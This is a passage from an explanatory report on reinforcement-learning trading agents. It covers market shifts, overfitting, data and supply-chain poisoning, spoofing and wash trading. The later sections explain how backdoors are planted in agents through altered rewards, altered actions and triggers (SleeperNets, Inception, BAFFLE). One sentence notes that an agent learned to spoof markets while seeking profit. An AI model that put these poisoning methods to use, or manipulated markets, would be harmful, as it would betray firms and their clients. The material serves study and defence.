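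When fees change, the same action earns a different amount. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) tests a similar change in a simulated market where households trade electricity. The price the grid pays for surplus power rose from 10 to 17 cents a unit, and the price it charges rose from 20 to 27. A seller offered 15 cents by another household would have done better to accept before the change, but to sell to the grid after it. A simple learning program had matched a language model before the change but did much worse afterwards without retraining, while the language model's results barely changed.

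These changes often occur together. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*. They classify a volatility jump in the middle of a sale as a change in how the market moves, and the unfamiliar states as its result. They also list two changes inside the trading system. The agent's inputs may describe the market differently, for example because a data feed starts rounding volumes, or the policy may run differently, for example at lower numerical precision. None of the studies they selected for comparison had tested either. No learning method did best under every kind of change in the benchmarks and small experiments they examined, so calling an agent "robust" means little unless you name the change it was tested on.

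### How small errors add up

The simulation lemma limits how much a change in the market can alter a policy's results. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the same policy trades in two markets, such as a simulator and the real one. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the standard version:

$$|V-\hat V| \le \frac{\varepsilon_r}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_p}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

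$V$ and $\hat V$ are the expected total discounted rewards in the two markets, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest difference in expected reward between the markets in any state. $\varepsilon_p$ is the largest sum, for any state, of the absolute differences in the probabilities of each possible next state. If the price rises with probability 50 per cent in the simulator and 50.05 per cent in the real market, and otherwise falls, the sum is 0.0005 + 0.0005 = 0.001.

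With $\gamma = 0.99$, the largest possible total reward is 100. If $\varepsilon_r = 0$ and $\varepsilon_p = 0.001$, the bound is about 5. An error of 0.001 in the rewards would add at most 0.1.

Transition errors do more harm because their effects last. With $\varepsilon_p = 0.001$, the simulated and real markets can be paired so that the chance of their diverging at each step is at most 1 in 2,000. But once they diverge they may never come back together, so the chance that they have diverged can reach 5 per cent after 100 steps and 39 per cent after 1,000. In the worst case, every later reward is lost. For example, suppose a market maker earns 1 at every step forever in the simulator, and the real market is identical except for a 1-in-2,000 chance at each step that trading collapses permanently. With a discount factor of 0.99, the market maker's expected return is 100 in the simulator and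 about 95 in the real market.

Lobel and Parr use this reasoning to derive the tightest possible bound. The standard one counts some of the probability error more than once, so it becomes useless when the error is large:

| $\varepsilon_p$ | Standard bound, out of 100 | Tightest bound, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

A policy trained in a simulator that doesn't match the real market can fall short of the best real-market policy by up to twice the bound on the simulator's error, because the simulator may overestimate how well the trained policy performs and also underestimate the best one.

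This is a worst case. A slightly wrong chance of a one-cent price rise would usually cost far less than 5 per cent, because the agent can earn nearly as much after a fall as after a rise. But the lemma requires the error to stay below $\varepsilon_p$ in every state, and nobody can check that for states missing from the data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a version that measures the error only on the available data and adds a term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the data. According to the survey, some developers also keep simulated runs under about ten steps so that errors have less time to build up. This is hard to do for a sale with 30 decisions.

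### An agent in the 2025 tariff shock

In *When Valid Signals Fail*, Yang (2026) trained an agent to trade 21 large US stocks on data from 2023 and 2024. During training, the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, averaged 16 and never exceeded 39. Yang then tested the agent on the first half of 2025, when US tariffs shook the market, and on the calmer second half.

The average Sharpe ratio was 0.01 in the first half and 0.81 in the second, and the largest fall from a peak averaged 35 per cent in the first half and 15 per cent in the second. This is weak evidence that unfamiliar conditions caused the agent's poorer results in the first half, because a Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, and a market shock hurts most people who hold stocks, however they chose them.

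Yang trained the agent five times, changing only the random seed. The spread between runs was nearly twice as wide during the shock as in the calm half. One run had a Sharpe ratio of 1.16 during the shock, while the other four averaged about −0.28. With only five runs, the wider spread could be chance, but training may also have left the agent's behaviour in such conditions largely dependent on the random seed.

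### Memorising past prices

An agent can fail on new data even if the market's underlying behaviour stays the same, because it may have memorised the old data. *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 100 heavily traded Chinese stocks. Each agent had 30 minutes to sell shares equal to 0.5 per cent of the previous day's volume. The researchers trained the agents on replayed order books from April to June 2022 and tested them on data from August. The table gives the cost in basis points relative to the average price over the half hour, so a negative number means the agent beat it.

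| Method | Cost in training | Cost in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Equal slices | – | 14.1 |
| Nevmyvaka and colleagues' 2006 method | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| A 2021 method, taught by a policy that knows future prices | −4.9 | 11.9 |
| Tuned Q-learning agent | 2.0 | 5.9 |
| Tuned agent using PPO, which adjusts the policy directly | −1.0 | 2.8 |
| The same PPO agent with compact market summaries | −5.0 | −4.9 |

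The 2021 method performed nearly as well as the best method in training but almost 17 basis points worse in testing, although its training results also varied enormously between runs. Zhang and colleagues show one agent that had learned to sell almost everything at the highest price in a recorded sequence, a strategy that does not work on any other day.

The researchers used artificial prices whose rules never changed to confirm that too little training data can cause this gap. With 1,000 samples, a standard agent scored 4.03 on its training data and 1.41 on new data. With 100,000 samples, the scores were 1.86 and 1.83. Some of the gap on real stocks may still come from changes in the market between spring and August, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of limited data.

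The remedy was an extra network that gives the agent less to memorise. It condenses the market data into a few numbers that help predict general features of the next few minutes, such as trend and volatility. This removed almost all of the gap for the PPO agent. But August came only a month after the end of the training data, so the result shows that the agent had stopped memorising, not that it could handle a very different market.

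### Learning from 256 markets

In a controlled study, more data helped only if it was varied. Acero (2026), in *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?*, trained networks to predict the next order in simulated markets. Each market, or regime, had its own settings, such as how often orders arrive and how strongly one order triggers others. Acero fixed the amount of training data at 400 million tokens and changed only the number of regimes it came from.

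A network trained on one regime had an average loss of 3.57 on new regimes (lower is better). Guessing at random among the valid options would have scored about 2.43, so the network did worse than chance because it put high probability on wrong answers. The loss fell steadily with more training regimes and reached 1.34 at 256, about as good as training on an unlimited supply of regimes. Larger networks or more data from the same regimes would not have made up for a lack of variety. With varied regimes, networks with only 150,000 parameters came close to the best possible score.

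A network trained this way infers the current regime's settings from the last few hundred orders and can track them as they change, so it does not need to have seen that regime before.

The number 256 applies to one family of simple simulators, and Acero tested a forecaster, not a trading agent. Real markets may need far more variety, and nobody knows how many regimes a year of records contains. A small test on real data from five NASDAQ stocks on a single day in 2012 supports the general point. Adding simulated markets with sudden bursts of activity and occasional very large orders cut the loss on real order sizes from 1.60 to 0.91, almost matching a simple model fitted to the real data.

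### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

No training set covers every market condition, so an agent also needs to recognize when it faces conditions its training didn't prepare it for. Qin and colleagues built FineFT, a system for trading cryptocurrency futures, to do this. To show the problem, they compressed hundreds of market indicators for Bitcoin into a single number every five minutes. In October 2022, a cluster of readings near −20 jumped to about 20.

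The jump is a real change in the data, but its size has no clear meaning because this kind of compression does not preserve distances. The researchers also chose the stretch of data for its high uncertainty. They give two different causes, interest rate rises by the US Federal Reserve in the main text and encouraging inflation figures in an appendix.

FineFT works in three stages:

1. It trains several Q-networks together. Each piece of experience mainly updates the network that already predicts it best, so the networks specialise, for example in rising or falling markets.
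2. It sorts a second set of data into types of market by price trend and keeps the most profitable network for each. For each type, it also trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses market states and reconstructs them. An autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar states badly.
3. During trading, it uses the network whose autoencoder best fits the recent market. If none fits well enough, a cautious rule takes over. This rule opens no new positions, and closes the existing one if the trade has fallen more than 5 per cent from its peak.

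The researchers trained FineFT on 2022 data and tested it on June to December 2023, borrowing to trade at five times its capital:

| Currency | FineFT: return | FineFT: largest fall | Most profitable of 12 rivals: return | That rival: largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | 76.9% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 42.6% |
| BNB | 83.7% | 15.5% | 86.7% | 34.9% |
| Ether | 39.1% | 17.0% | 48.7% | 48.3% |
| DOT | 18.4% | 21.9% | 220.4% | 32.4% |

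FineFT had much smaller falls than the most profitable rivals, but on DOT it returned about 200 percentage points less than one of them. That rival lost 75 per cent on Ether, so nobody could have counted on its DOT return in advance. The researchers did not repeat the tests with different random seeds, so luck could explain part of any single result. The Bitcoin jump happened during FineFT's training year, so the test does not show how the system would have handled it.

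In the Bitcoin test, the cautious rule was active most of the time, and more often as the market moved further from the training data. An agent like this protects its owner from unfamiliar markets largely by not trading in them. The threshold for switching is also hard to set. *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026) points out that a slow detector keeps the wrong policy in use after a change, while a fast one switches needlessly, which can incur trading costs in a real market.

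### Agents change the market they learned from

The agent's own trades cause some of these changes. When the agent selling 10,000 shares thins out the bids with its first orders, it produces an order book slightly unlike any in its training data. It handles that book a little worse, and its next order moves the market further from that data. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) describes this as a known weakness of programs that learn by copying recorded traders. These programs have no reward to indicate that they have drifted.

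Qin and colleagues suggest that traders who keep losing money change their strategies within several days, and that this is why the same market indicators change meaning. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (2025) describes an arms race in which a popular strategy becomes less profitable as more firms adopt it. If many firms train similar agents on the same records, each agent will trade against many competitors that are absent from those records.

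Retraining doesn't end this loop. The new data include the old policy's effects, so the next version learns to trade in a market where the old policy is still active, then changes that market by replacing it. The reasoning is sound, but these studies don't measure how much of the change in any real market comes from learning agents.

### What the remedies cost

**Harder training markets.** *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) trained a market maker against an opponent that chose unfavourable market conditions, and found that it coped better when the test market differed from the training one. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, gave the opponent more to control, including how strongly trades trigger other trades and how far they move the price. They also gave the market maker a memory of its recent history.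 The table shows the average result in the worst tenth of simulated runs:

| Training | Standard market | A harsh market |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed market | 3.9 | −4.9 |
| Random markets | 9.4 | −1.4 |
| Opponent controls three settings | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| Opponent controls six settings, agent has memory | 14.6 | 10.7 |

The gains in the harsh market are large, but they can't all come from robustness. The first agent trained in exactly the standard market and still did worst there, which suggests it was poorly trained. Memory is one of two ways the last agent differs from the others, so it may explain part of that agent's advantage. The harsh market was also within the range of conditions the opponent could choose during training. An opponent that is too strong can also teach the agent to avoid trading altogether, which the 2020 paper calls a frequent problem in market making.

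Offline learning methods that keep an agent close to the actions in its dataset guard against untested actions, but they help much less when the market has changed, because then even a familiar action has an unknown result. *Your Offline Policy is Not Trustworthy* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found two such methods inadequate for this reason.

MetaTrader alters the market data. One version turns the day's biggest gains into losses, another reverses 64-day stretches, and a third keeps only every fourth day. The agent estimates an action's value as the lowest value across the original and altered data. MetaTrader earned higher returns than earlier methods on Chinese and US stocks. But a reversed market may not resemble any future market, and the method assumes that the agent's own trades do not move prices.

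**Retraining.** Many firms retrain their models at regular intervals because recent data resemble tomorrow's market more closely than old data do. This can take little computing time; all of the FineFT experiments took six hours on four graphics cards. The main drawback is that models can memorise a short window of recent data more easily, as Zhang and colleagues showed with artificial prices. Yuan and colleagues compromise by training on the older data first and then fine-tuning on the most recent part. Each retrained policy also needs testing again, and each new batch of data could contain errors or have been tampered with.

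### Unfamiliar states and security

A developer can test an agent only in market conditions that appear in the data or that someone thought to simulate. Nobody knows what the agent will do in other conditions, and a fault that appears only in those conditions can pass unnoticed through every test, whether it arose by accident or an attacker planted it. Other traders can sometimes create these untested conditions with their own orders.

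Detectors like FineFT's reduce this risk but can also become a target. Someone who can make the market look unfamiliar could stop the agent from opening new positions, and might profit from its absence. Qin and colleagues tested their detector on historical price data, not against a trader trying to trigger it.

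## Who could tamper with the training sources, and how?

Any trader can change the record that future agents will learn from, because orders sent to an exchange become part of its data. Altering a price file, a simulator or a finished model takes more access, usually that of an insider, a supplier or an intruder. Criminals have repeatedly put malicious code into software that trading and AI developers install, but in the known cases they stole passwords and money rather than altering training.

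### Degrading, steering or planting a backdoor

NIST (2025) sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. Its classification, by Vassilev and colleagues, is still the agency's current edition.

An availability attack makes the model worse at everything. A rival might scatter false prices through a dataset so that every agent trained on it trades badly. A targeted attack steers the model only in a few chosen cases. For example, someone might edit the prices after one company's earnings announcements so that agents learn to buy its shares on those days. A backdoor causes harm only when the attacker produces the pattern that triggers it.

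According to NIST, developers can usually detect availability attacks by monitoring performance, because the damage is large. Monitoring works less well in trading, where results are noisy. If poisoned data cut an agent's true Sharpe ratio from 1 to 0.5, a developer would need about 16 years of live returns to detect the fall at two standard errors, even if they knew the original ratio exactly. Detecting a fall from 2 to −1 would take about five months. A developer with a clean copy of the data could detect the damage much sooner by training a second agent on it and comparing the two. NIST calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging" to defend against.

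An attacker's power also depends on which parts of the data they control. In supervised learning, each training example has a label, which is the correct answer. In a clean-label attack, the attacker can alter the examples but not the labels, and planting a backdoor this way typically takes more poisoned examples than when the attacker can change both. Similarly, a manipulative trader can add orders to the record but can't dictate how the price then moves, while someone who edits the data file can change both the orders and the prices.

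### Points of entry

The gains in this table are what an attacker could hope for. For most rows, there is no documented attack on a trading agent.

| Entry point | Who has access | What they could change | What they might gain | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange records | Any trader, by placing orders; exchange staff, directly | Volume, waiting orders, short-lived price moves | Quick profit, a higher exchange ranking, or agents that react predictably | The exchange or a regulator; outsiders rarely know who traded |
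| Data vendors and free datasets | Vendor staff, volunteer maintainers, intruders | Prices, timestamps, which companies appear | Agents that misjudge a chosen asset | A user who compares the data with a second source |
| Text sources | Anyone who can publish online | News and posts that agents read | Trades that favour the attacker's own holdings | Readers, if the false story is prominent |
| Simulator code | Maintainers, contributors, the firm's own developers | Trading costs, rewards, how prices respond | Agents that trade badly, or on cue | A code reviewer, or a developer who compares simulated trades with real ones |
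| Opponent agents supplied with a simulator | Whoever trained them | Only the opponents' own orders | A hidden response that the attacker can trigger later | Probably nobody, since each order is valid |
| Software packages | Maintainers, or thieves who take over their accounts | Anything the training program does | Keys and funds at once; altered agents in principle | Security companies, sometimes within hours |
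| Cloud training | The provider's staff, or anyone with a stolen login | Data, code and parameters | Altered agents, or a copy of the strategy | The firm, if the access logs survive |
| Downloaded models | The original developer, or someone who uploads an altered copy | Parameters | A backdoor in every agent built on the model | A user who checks the file against the original |
| The firm's own model files | Employees | Parameters of live models | Higher pay, or revenge | Colleagues, if the firm records each change |

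NIST cites research showing that an attacker with little money could control part of the public data that developers use to train models. A careful user of FinRL-Meta would therefore have to check every data source they take from it.

Text is even easier to tamper with. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (2026) describes an attacker who has no access to the trading system but plants false content on web pages that language-model agents read. The attacks in that paper target agents that are already trained, but a planted story can also end up in the news archives that developers use for training.

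Most earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning required the power to change what the agent observes or the rewards it receives. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, argue that anyone with that much control would hardly need a backdoor. Their attacker only supplies an opponent for the agent to train against, and the opponent only makes legal moves. It usually plays to win, but occasionally makes a particular sequence of moves. If the agent responds as the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose. The researchers tested this attack on games. In a simulated market, the equivalent might be a programmed trader that sells to the agent too cheaply whenever the agent responds to its signal as the attacker wants.

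An attack can stay hidden for longer in a software component. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) considers the part of a training program that stores the agent's experience. Developers rarely inspect it, because even small changes to such code can spoil training. If an attacker corrupts this component, retraining the agent from scratch doesn't help, since the component will corrupt the new policy too. An attacker can also alter a finished model's parameters and upload it again under a nearly identical name. The paper's experiments used Atari games, not markets.

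### Fake trades in the public record

A wash trader acts as both buyer and seller, so the record shows a trade although nobody has taken on or given up any risk. Crypto exchanges and token projects may do this to attract customers, according to VoxEU. *High-Frequency Market Manipulation Detection with a Markov-modulated Hawkes process* (2025) notes that an exchange's ranking depends greatly on the volume it reports. Most large centralised exchanges stop an account from trading with itself, but one person can open many accounts. Splitting a large fake trade into small ones makes it harder to spot and distorts the rate at which trades arrive, which developers use to build simulators such as the Hawkes models described earlier.

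Estimates of wash trading vary widely even for one marketplace. Polymarket is a prediction market where people use cryptocurrency to trade on the outcomes of events. Fortune (2025) reports an estimate by Columbia University researchers that 45 per cent of sports trading and 17 per cent of election trading there was fictitious. Polymarket had not been charging transaction fees, so such trades cost little. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) flagged 13.8 per cent of the shares traded in the markets it studied. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) found a median of 0.97 per cent across 600 markets, with a maximum of 22.2 per cent.

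These studies cover different sets of markets, and a median market is not the same thing as a share of all trading. The method also matters. The lowest estimate comes from a detector that misses schemes involving several accounts, so it is a lower bound. *Whether Is Not When* uses a network method from Sirolly and colleagues that can find such schemes. Each account starts with a score $x^0$, the share of its trading that took place in markets where it later closed its position. The program then repeatedly updates the scores:

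$$x \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x^0 + Bx\right)$$

Here each entry of $B$ is the share of one account's trading that it did with another account. Two accounts that start with a score of 1 and trade only with each other stay at 1. An account that starts at 1 but trades only with investors who score 0.1 ends up at 0.55. The method classifies a trade as a wash trade if both sides score above a threshold.

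*The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* cites earlier estimates of 25 to 70 per cent for unregulated crypto exchanges. Economy Middle East's *Suspected wash trading on blockchains estimated at $2.57 billion* gives that total for trades recorded on public blockchains in 2024.

The network method requires records of which accounts traded with each other. Centralised crypto exchanges usually publish the price, size and time of each trade but not the traders' identities. *Detecting Unusual Trading Patterns on Cryptocurrency Exchanges by Means of Complexity Measures* (Zwydak, Wątorek and colleagues, 2026) therefore looks for statistical oddities in records from four exchanges between April and June 2025. After mid-May, the number of Bitcoin and Ether trades on Bitget rose sharply without a matching rise in the amount traded or in price movements. Many of the trades were small, and their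 timing looked more like random noise. This fits artificial trading but doesn't prove it. A developer who trains an agent on these records can see that trading changed in May but can't tell which trades to delete.

### What fake volume could teach an agent

Fake volume makes a market look easier to trade in than it is. Under the square-root law, impact depends on the size of an order relative to daily volume. Suppose a developer builds a simulator with this law, takes the amplitude from an honest market, and uses the volume that the exchange reports. If only genuine volume absorbs the agent's orders, the simulator will understate the agent's impact:

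| Share of reported volume that is fake | Real impact, compared with the simulator's |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% higher |
| 13.8% | 8% higher |
| 45% | 35% higher |
| 70% | 83% higher |

The error is small at the lower estimates and serious at the higher ones. It would largely cancel out if the developer had estimated the amplitude from the same inflated record. But an agent that limits itself to 10 per cent of reported volume would still make up a third of genuine trading on an exchange where 70 per cent of that volume is fake.

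When a market-making agent trains on replayed data, recorded wash trades can fill its simulated orders, so it earns the spread on them. A live wash trader tries to avoid trading with strangers, so much of this income may not exist in live trading.

Wash trading can also leave misleading patterns in prices. *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021) found that returns tended to be higher in weeks with more wash trading, and that prices tended to reverse the following week. An agent trained on this data could learn to sell after a surge in volume. That rule might work on the same exchange, but it would fail if the exchange stopped faking trades or if the agent moved to a market without wash trading. The study shows an association, so rising prices may also encourage people to fake more volume.

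There seems to be no study of how wash trades in training data affect a trained agent. A researcher could test this without much difficulty by training one agent on the full record and another on the same record without the flagged trades, then comparing them on an exchange with little wash trading.

### Orders meant to be cancelled

Spoofing contaminates the record of waiting orders. In the small order book at the start of this reference, 1,800 shares are waiting on each side. A spoofer who wants to sell at a higher price posts an order to buy 5,400 shares at 49.98, one cent below the best bid. The buy side now holds 80 per cent of all waiting shares, and traders who watch the whole book may raise their prices. The spoofer sells to them and cancels the large order. The spoofer ran little risk of having to buy, because 1,800 shares were ahead of the large order in the queue.

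The best bid and ask still show the same 800 and 400 shares, so a measure of imbalance that covers only the best prices would miss the spoof. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, therefore included each order's distance from the current price. They trained a network on Bitcoin and Ether orders from the Coinbase exchange to predict the price one second ahead, and used it to calculate what a spoofer could expect to gain from each order. They concluded that 31 per cent of large orders could have spoofed the market, though many of those orders were probably genuine.

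After a spoofer cancels an order, the order and the price move it caused stay in the data. An agent trained on many such episodes may learn to buy when it sees a large buy order, which would make it easy to fool in live trading. It may also learn to spoof, although the agent in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) learned to do so by seeking profit, without contaminated data.

Most people who spoof or fake volume probably want a quick profit or a better ranking, and any harm to agents later trained on the data is a side effect. Someone could also use these methods to poison agents deliberately, perhaps at modest cost. With a 0.1 per cent fee on each side, a million dollars of wash trades would cost 2,000 dollars, and an exchange that faked its own volume would pay no fees. But the attacker would not know which firms will train on the manipulated data or how they will clean it. The pattern would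 also have to recur often enough to stand out among millions of genuine orders. A thinly traded asset is a more plausible target than a large company's shares, because one trader can supply much of its record.

Regular retraining would help the attacker, who could keep adding to the record until an agent picked up the pattern. NIST describes a similar weakness in software that detects attacks on industrial equipment. Operators often retrain it on recent data, so an attacker can imitate faulty sensor readings during training and teach the software to ignore a real attack later.

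### Break-ins at software suppliers

At least two known attacks targeted trading software. JFrog's *Malicious PyPI Package Hijacks MEXC Orders, Steals Crypto Tokens* describes a fake add-on for ccxt, a Python library with more than 93 million downloads that is used to trade on crypto exchanges. The add-on redirected users' orders from the MEXC exchange to the attacker's server and sent their secret keys there too, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious PyPI Package Targets* (2025).

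The other attack, in early 2026, used the official software for dYdX, a decentralised crypto exchange. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malicious versions could steal wallet credentials and let the attacker run code on the victim's computer. GitLab's *A single post-release of dydx-v4-client contained obfuscated multi-stage loader* (2026) explains that the attacker took over an account with permission to publish the package and hid the malicious code under 100 layers of encoding.

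Attackers have also compromised general AI tools that a trading firm might use. OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026) records malicious code in a library for training neural networks. In October 2026, attackers released a malicious version of LiteLLM, which connects programs to language models from different companies. That version was online for less than three hours, but people download LiteLLM about 23 million times a week, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). Its code ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

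A month later, two releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework carried code that stole cloud credentials. The framework kept working as usual (Help Net Security, *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework*, 2026), so a developer would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

These reports describe credential theft, with no mention of attackers changing an agent's data, rewards or policy. But the access could have been enough to make such changes. Malicious code on a training machine may be able to rewrite whatever the training program can, and a stolen cloud login may give access to the storage where a firm keeps its data and models. Developers also use ccxt to download past prices, so a corrupted version could insert false ones.

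Theft is an easier way to make money than poisoning an agent. Someone with the credentials for a trading account can empty it the same day. A poisoned agent pays the attacker only if the firm deploys it, gives it enough money, and trades in a market where the attacker can take the other side.

### The Two Sigma case

The known case closest to a poisoned trading agent involved an employee. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Jian Wu, who developed models at the hedge fund Two Sigma, with secretly manipulating at least 14 of them between November 2021 and August 2023. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) says that Two Sigma used the models to predict the performance of securities.

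Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* reports that only Two Sigma's engineering team could update the file containing its models' code, but other staff could freely change a database that held the parameters of some live models. Employees knew about vulnerabilities in some models by March 2019, and the firm took more than four years to address them. Carlton Fields, a law firm, writes that one employee made dozens of unauthorised changes.

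Wu's alleged motive was higher pay. According to the indictment, as summarised by Foley & Lardner (2025), he received about 23 million dollars for one year and made further changes to hide the tampering after Two Sigma discovered it. Caixin Global (2025) puts the harm to clients at 165 million dollars.

NIST would class this as model poisoning, because Wu allegedly changed the parameters directly rather than the training data. The reports do not describe the models as reinforcement learning agents, but an agent's policy is also stored as parameters in a file. An employee who can edit that file can change the agent's behavior without poisoning its training.

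### Why a poisoned agent might stay hidden

There seems to be no public case of anyone poisoning a trading agent through its training data or simulator. It may never have happened, because stealing keys is much easier, but a successful attack would also be hard to recognise. Trading agents often lose money for ordinary reasons, and a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears. NIST cites research showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. In market data, a trigger might look like any other pattern that happened to precede a price rise.

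A firm that found a poisoned agent would have reasons to keep quiet, since disclosure could alarm clients and reveal how it trades. It might also lack proof, because attackers can delete records of their actions, as the LiteLLM attackers did using one engineer's account. At Two Sigma, the alleged changes went on for almost two years even though staff had warned senior management that employees could make such changes.

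## Can altered training records plant hidden behaviour in a trading agent?

Altered training records can plant hidden behaviour in a trading agent, at least in a small simulated task where the attacker controls the training. Researchers did this in 2024 with an agent that trades Bitcoin on past prices. Nobody seems to have published a test that planted a backdoor through market data alone, or that used a trigger made of real prices or orders.

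### Why a good backtest cannot rule out a backdoor

A backdoor has two aims. The agent should take the attacker's chosen action whenever the trigger is present, and it should trade normally the rest of the time. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, writes them as

$$\pi_b(\cdot \mid x) \approx \pi_c(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \pi_b(\cdot \mid f(x)) \approx \pi_t(\cdot \mid f(x))$$

Here $x$ is what the agent observes, and $f(x)$ is the same observation with the trigger added. $\pi_b$ is the policy with the backdoor, $\pi_c$ is a clean policy, and $\pi_t$ is the behaviour the attacker wants. The trigger can be a single observation or a sequence of events.

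On data without the trigger, the two policies trade almost identically and earn almost the same Sharpe ratio, so a longer backtest on such data doesn't help reveal the hidden behaviour.

Even if the trigger appears in the test data by accident, the developer may not notice. Suppose the agent's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1 per cent, and one activation in a five-year backtest costs it 1 per cent. That lowers the average annual return by 0.2 percentage points, which is far smaller than the average's standard error of about 7 points.

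### How false rewards teach obedience

To plant a backdoor, an attacker can add a trigger to some of the recorded observations and change the rewards so that the attacker's chosen action appears to earn a high reward. Early attacks gave a fixed bonus for taking that action when the trigger was present and an equal penalty for taking any other. Rathbun, Amato and Oprea showed in *SleeperNets* (2024) that this approach can't work for every task, however large the bonus.

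Suppose the attacker wants the trigger to make an agent sell all its shares at once, and doing so costs the agent 30 dollars in later rewards compared with waiting. A bonus of 10 dollars for selling and a penalty of 10 dollars for waiting make a difference of only 20 dollars, so the agent still does better by waiting. A much larger bonus would make selling the better choice, but the agent might then learn to stretch out every sale to collect more bonuses, and its normal trading would suffer.

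In SleeperNets, the attacker waits until a training episode is over, when all its rewards are known. The attacker then changes the recorded reward for the triggered decision to cancel out the rewards that followed it, so that only obeying the trigger counts. A second change, to the reward just before the trigger, keeps the reward for obeying from affecting ordinary decisions. Rathbun and colleagues proved that the best policy for the altered task always obeys the trigger, and that without the trigger it is also the best policy for the original task. They also ran experiments, because real training may not find the best policy.

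### SleeperNets and the Bitcoin agent

One of the six test tasks was trading Bitcoin. The agent observed daily price bars from a period between 2020 and 2024 when Bitcoin was booming. The action the attacker chose for the agent was to bet everything on a fall in the price.

With the trigger added to every observation, the agent took that action 100 per cent of the time. Agents trained with two earlier methods, TrojDRL and BadRL, took it 97.5 and 38.8 per cent of the time. The researchers used less invasive versions of both methods so that the attacker's access would be closer to that in SleeperNets. Without the trigger, all three agents earned on average at least as much as an agent trained on clean records. These results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 18.5 percentage points for SleeperNets, so a modest loss could have gone unnoticed.

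The 100 per cent figure comes from the best of several settings, each with three training runs. In another setting, average success was 66.7 per cent, and the spread was exactly what two complete successes and one complete failure would produce.

The attacker could alter at most 0.005 per cent of observations, or 500 in 10 million. The attack program altered only 0.0006 per cent, or 60 in 10 million, because it paused whenever the agent was already obeying every time. To know when to pause, the program had to keep testing the agent during training, which someone who only supplies data cannot do.

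The attack therefore needs control of the training process, for example through a break-in to the firm's server. Rathbun and colleagues argue that such break-ins are common, and cite a Verizon report that counted 5,175 of them. Altering only a tiny share of the records makes the attack hard to spot, but it is still not easy to carry out, and an intruder with that much control would have easier ways to make money. A supplier who trains agents for other firms is more worrying, because the supplier has this access from the start.

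The task was also small and public. It covered one asset and fewer than 2,000 different days, far less than a firm would use to train an agent for the order book. The agent could reverse its bad bet the next day, so obeying the trigger cost it only one day's price change. The researchers suspect that this is why most of the attacks worked on this task. If they are right, agents that can quickly undo a mistake may be easier to backdoor, though a single trading task is weak evidence.

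### Keeping the rewards within normal limits

SleeperNets sometimes needs rewards far outside the usual range. In one Atari game where rewards normally fall between 0 and 1, SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards from about −5 to 6. A developer could easily spot these, and many training programs clip extreme rewards anyway. When *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) kept the altered rewards within normal limits, SleeperNets' success on the same Atari game fell to 55.6 per cent.

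Their new attack also changes the recorded actions. The attacker finds moments when the agent did well, adds the trigger to the record, and replaces the agent's action with the one the attacker wants. Suppose an agent waits and the price rises. The altered record shows that the agent saw the trigger, sold everything and then did well. An agent trained on many such records will learn to expect good results from selling when it sees the trigger.

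The attack worked 100 per cent of the time on five of seven tasks, four of them Atari games and the other a simulated robot car. It worked 93.2 per cent of the time on a computer-network defence task and 61.6 per cent on a task of merging on a highway. The earlier methods never exceeded 6 per cent on those two. Without changing the actions, the attack's success on the network task stayed below 5 per cent. The highway task was hard to attack even though the attacker altered 10 per cent of the records, compared with 0.1 to 1 per cent for the other tasks.

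Rathbun and colleagues did not include the Bitcoin task this time, and their attacker still needs access to the records as the agent produces them.

False trading records of this kind may be inconsistent, because the reward and the agent's remaining shares both follow from the recorded sale. A developer can check for this by recalculating both. An attacker inside the training process could also falsify the holdings or switch off the check, but someone who only supplies a file would have to make all the figures agree.

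### Attacks on fixed datasets

A firm that buys market data doesn't give the seller access to its training process, so attacks on fixed datasets match this situation more closely. The attacker in *BAFFLE*, by Gong, Yang and colleagues (2022), only has to publish a dataset of states, actions and rewards. The attacker first trains an agent to earn as little reward as possible, to find out which actions are bad. The poisoned records pair the trigger with those actions and high rewards.

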